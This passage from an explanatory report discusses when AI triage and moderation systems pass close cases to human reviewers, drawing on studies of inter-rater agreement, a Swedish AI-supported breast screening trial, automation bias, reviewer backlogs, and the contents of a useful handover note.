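where *L* is again the cost of a mistake, and *M* is the cost of the review plus the cost of the delays it will cause for later cases. If a mistake costs 10 and *M* is 1 on a quiet day, the system defers whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises *M* to 4, the threshold falls to 60%. A call on which the model is 70% likely to be right then goes to a nurse on the quiet day but not on the busy one.

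Saketos and colleagues ran tests with Qwen models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue of cases awaiting review into account made no difference when reviewers finished each case before the next arrived, but was essential when they fell behind.

The method has two weaknesses for close cases. It assumes that reviewers are always right, and it treats all cases with the same level of agreement alike. The system would therefore probably accept the consistent but wrong answer that the flawed helpline model gave at 13.8 kg. Sending a small random sample of confident answers to reviewers would help uncover such errors.

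### How well people agree near the line

Reviewers are most useful when they are reliable on close cases, but these are also the cases on which people disagree most. Researchers often measure agreement between two people by *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the share of cases on which they agree and *C* is the share expected by chance. If two nurses each send an ambulance on half of their calls, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that allows any number of raters. On both, as on the weighted kappa described earlier, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

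In *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025) played 15 recorded emergency calls to 21 nurses at the dispatch centre in Venice. Two senior nurses had rated each call from 0 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more meant sending an ambulance urgently. When the calls are grouped by rating, agreement is lower near a rating of 6.

| Senior nurses' rating | Number of calls | Average share of nurses who agreed with them |
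|---|---|---|
| 1–2 or 9–10 | 7 | 92% |
| 3–4 or 7–8 | 4 | 77% |
| 5–6 | 4 | 64% |

On one call rated 5, only 29% of the nurses agreed with the senior nurses. That figure is an estimate of what the nurses would have decided if they had all been equally cautious. The statistical model behind it started from the senior nurses' ratings, which may have made agreement look higher than it was. Even so, the average kappa between pairs of nurses was only 0.47.

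Vicovaro and colleagues distinguish two reasons for disagreement. Nurses may differ about how serious a call is, or they may agree on that but differ about how serious a call must be to justify an urgent ambulance. Most of the 21 nurses had similar thresholds, but three waited for clearly stronger signs than their colleagues and one acted on clearly weaker ones. A close case passed to one of those four could get a different answer than most of their colleagues would give. A service can reduce this variation by setting one threshold for everyone, but if nurses differ about how serious a call is, they need training on particular kinds of case.

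Two studies of written cases show how much agreement can vary between services. In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses judged 30 cases, and their agreement had an alpha of 0.78. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) gave 30 cases to 34 Swedish ambulance nurses, who used a different scale with four levels of urgency. Agreement was lower, with an alpha of 0.60. All the ambulance nurses agreed on only three cases, and nine cases received all four levels.

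When Deshayes and colleagues reduced the four levels to urgent and non-urgent, alpha fell to 0.47. Part of the fall may come from the measure, because the version of alpha for four levels gives partial credit for near misses. But the lower figure is for the decision that matters most. In four cases, nurses' disagreements about how well the patient could move were enough to put the patient's score on different sides of the line between urgent and non-urgent. More experienced nurses did not assign detectably different levels of urgency, though a study of 34 people could easily miss such a difference.

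Real patients show a similar pattern. *Agreement between EMS provider-assigned prehospital triage and initial emergency department triage* (Kim, Moon and Paek, 2026) compared the urgency levels that ambulance crews and hospital staff gave 4,729 patients in South Korea. The levels matched for 48% of the children and 53% of the adults. They differed by two or more steps on the five-step scale for only about 7% of each group, so most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. Some disagreements may reflect changes in the patient's condition on the way to hospital rather than differences in judgment.

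The reviewer's profession can matter too. In *Consensus between healthcare professionals on the "appropriateness" of attendances*, five professionals, including a family doctor, a paramedic and an emergency consultant, read the files of 77 patients at an Irish emergency department. They agreed 56% of the time on whether a family doctor could have managed the patient instead.

A reviewer may also be less accurate than the model. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared the urgency levels that nurses and AI models gave about 1,500 children with the levels physicians gave. Nurses matched the physicians 53% of the time, ChatGPT 4o (now an old model) 76%, and Grok 3 47%. The study treated the physicians' level as correct by definition, and its figures cover all the children, not just the close cases. The results still show why a hospital should measure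 its reviewers' accuracy before passing cases to them.

Content moderators disagree at similar rates. *Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 comments (a kappa of 0.46) and 13% of 134. At the Polish site Wykop, five trained moderators judge each post that users report, and *BAN-PL* (2023) found a kappa of 0.59 among them. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled Bluesky posts, the two annotators agreed on every post in a set chosen to be safe, but disagreed on 163 of the 1,000 that Bluesky had moderated.

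Written rules help people agree to some extent. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged posts that Facebook had deleted. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions.

One response to disagreement is to use several reviewers. A system called *Venire* looks for cases on which moderators are likely to disagree and sends them to a panel. If three reviewers are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 72% of the time. This 7-point gain takes three times the labour, and it shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. When panel members apply different standards, their vote can't settle which standard is right, but the verdict is less likely to depend on who happened to be on duty.

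### A randomised trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence that a machine can direct human attention well comes from a Swedish breast screening trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of the mammograms at each score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more.

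| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the rest from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no detectable increase in false alarms. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed the AI-supported procedure was not substantially worse on that measure.

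Because the women were randomly assigned to a procedure, the trial is good evidence that the AI procedure as a whole works. It can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning the readers, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk scores and the marks, and had instructions to call back women in the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Screening is only a partial model for decisions that depend on one stated fact. A second radiologist can notice a faint shadow that the first one missed, but a second nurse reading the same message can't discover a weight that the parent never gave, so someone has to ask for it. The score also measures the risk of cancer, not how close the case is, and for an overdose, risk and closeness can be very different. A child who has taken five times the dose limit is at high risk, but the advice is obvious, while a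 child just below the limit needs a careful check of their weight.

A person also read every mammogram in the trial, so the results don't show that a system can safely decide the low-risk cases alone. Researchers could check the radiologists' decisions against biopsies and later diagnoses, but a moderator who misjudges a post's purpose may never find out.

### How handovers fail

**Human reviewers tend to follow an AI system's suggestions, even wrong ones.** In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

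Review can lose much of its benefit when reviewers accept the system's answer without checking it. Suppose the system alone would get 60 of 100 close calls right, and a reviewer judging for herself would get 90. If she accepts the system's answer on a random half of them, she gets about 75 right, and the gain from review falls from 30 correct decisions to 15. If she always accepts it, the gain is zero, even though the records show that a person checked every case.

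A reviewer can guard against this by deciding before seeing the machine's verdict. In the Swedish trial, radiologists first read each mammogram without the marks and then turned them on, although they could see the risk score throughout. The trial did not test whether this order helped. Wykop similarly sends appeals only to moderators who did not make the original decision.

If a system passes 120 calls a day to nurses who can handle 100, the backlog grows by 20 calls a day. After five days, a new caller waits a full day, which is too long for the parent of a poisoned child.

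Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated the effect of limited staff on a much larger scale. Using tweets from one day in September 2022, they simulated moderators reviewing the highest-ranked tweets first. The ranking combined a model's hatefulness score with the attention each tweet received in its first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review prevented only 24.5% of people's exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets remained almost unmoderated.

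The models were not accurate enough to remove tweets on their own, but they ranked about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue. They deliberately assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real cost may be lower.

Saketos and colleagues raise the threshold for deferral, which keeps the queue short by letting the model make more of the decisions. When a triage system passes a case to a nurse, it should also give safe advice for the wait, such as telling a parent whether to set off for hospital now.

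**The note omits the deciding fact.** Suppose the nurse receives this note: "Possible paracetamol overdose, young child, anxious father, confidence 55%." It doesn't mention the amount taken or the child's weight, so she has to start again. A wrong fact is worse than a missing one, since she may not think to check it. In the drug case described earlier, a judge who read only LexGuard's summary could have reduced the sentence for a surrender that never happened.

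Better handovers between doctors can prevent harm. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% at nine hospitals after junior doctors learned a standard way to hand over patients at the end of a shift. The standard handover includes a plan for what to do if the patient's condition changes, much like a conditional answer. The study compared the hospitals before and after a programme that also included training and feedback, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

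### What a good handover contains

A reviewer needs to know which fact decides the case, what is known about it and where that information came from, and what the answer would be each way. The notes for three of the examples in earlier sections could look like this, with some details invented:

| Case | Deciding fact | What is known | Answer each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child who swallowed 2,100 mg | Does she weigh more than 14 kg? | Her father guesses 14.5 kg but has not weighed her since spring | More than 14 kg: stay at home. Otherwise: go to hospital |
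| Post showing uncovered breasts | Is it for health education? | The image is headed "Breast Cancer"; nobody has checked the caption | Yes: keep. No, and no other exception applies: remove |
| Courier with a parcel of drugs | Did he know what was in it? | He denies it; a text message from the sender is ambiguous | Yes: guilty, if the other conditions are met. No: not guilty |

With the first note, the nurse can ask the father to weigh the child, and the case may take her a minute. The note should also include the original message, so she can check the facts and notice anything the system missed. If the father has no scales, she needs the helpline's fallback, which is to send the child to hospital.

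The system's verdict should come last, or stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded hers. The "answer each way" column doesn't reveal that verdict, because it states what the rule requires for each possible fact. The column can still mislead her if the system has chosen the wrong deciding fact, which is another reason to include the original message.

If a case is close because guidelines disagree, as with the four-year-old who took 160 mg per kg of paracetamol, the note should give the answer under each guideline. A case like this should go to the helpline's medical director, who can choose which guideline to follow and set the rule for later calls.

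After each review, the nurse should record the weight she obtained and the advice she gave. The helpline can then compare her decisions and the system's with what happened to the children, and find out which kinds of call she handles better than the system.
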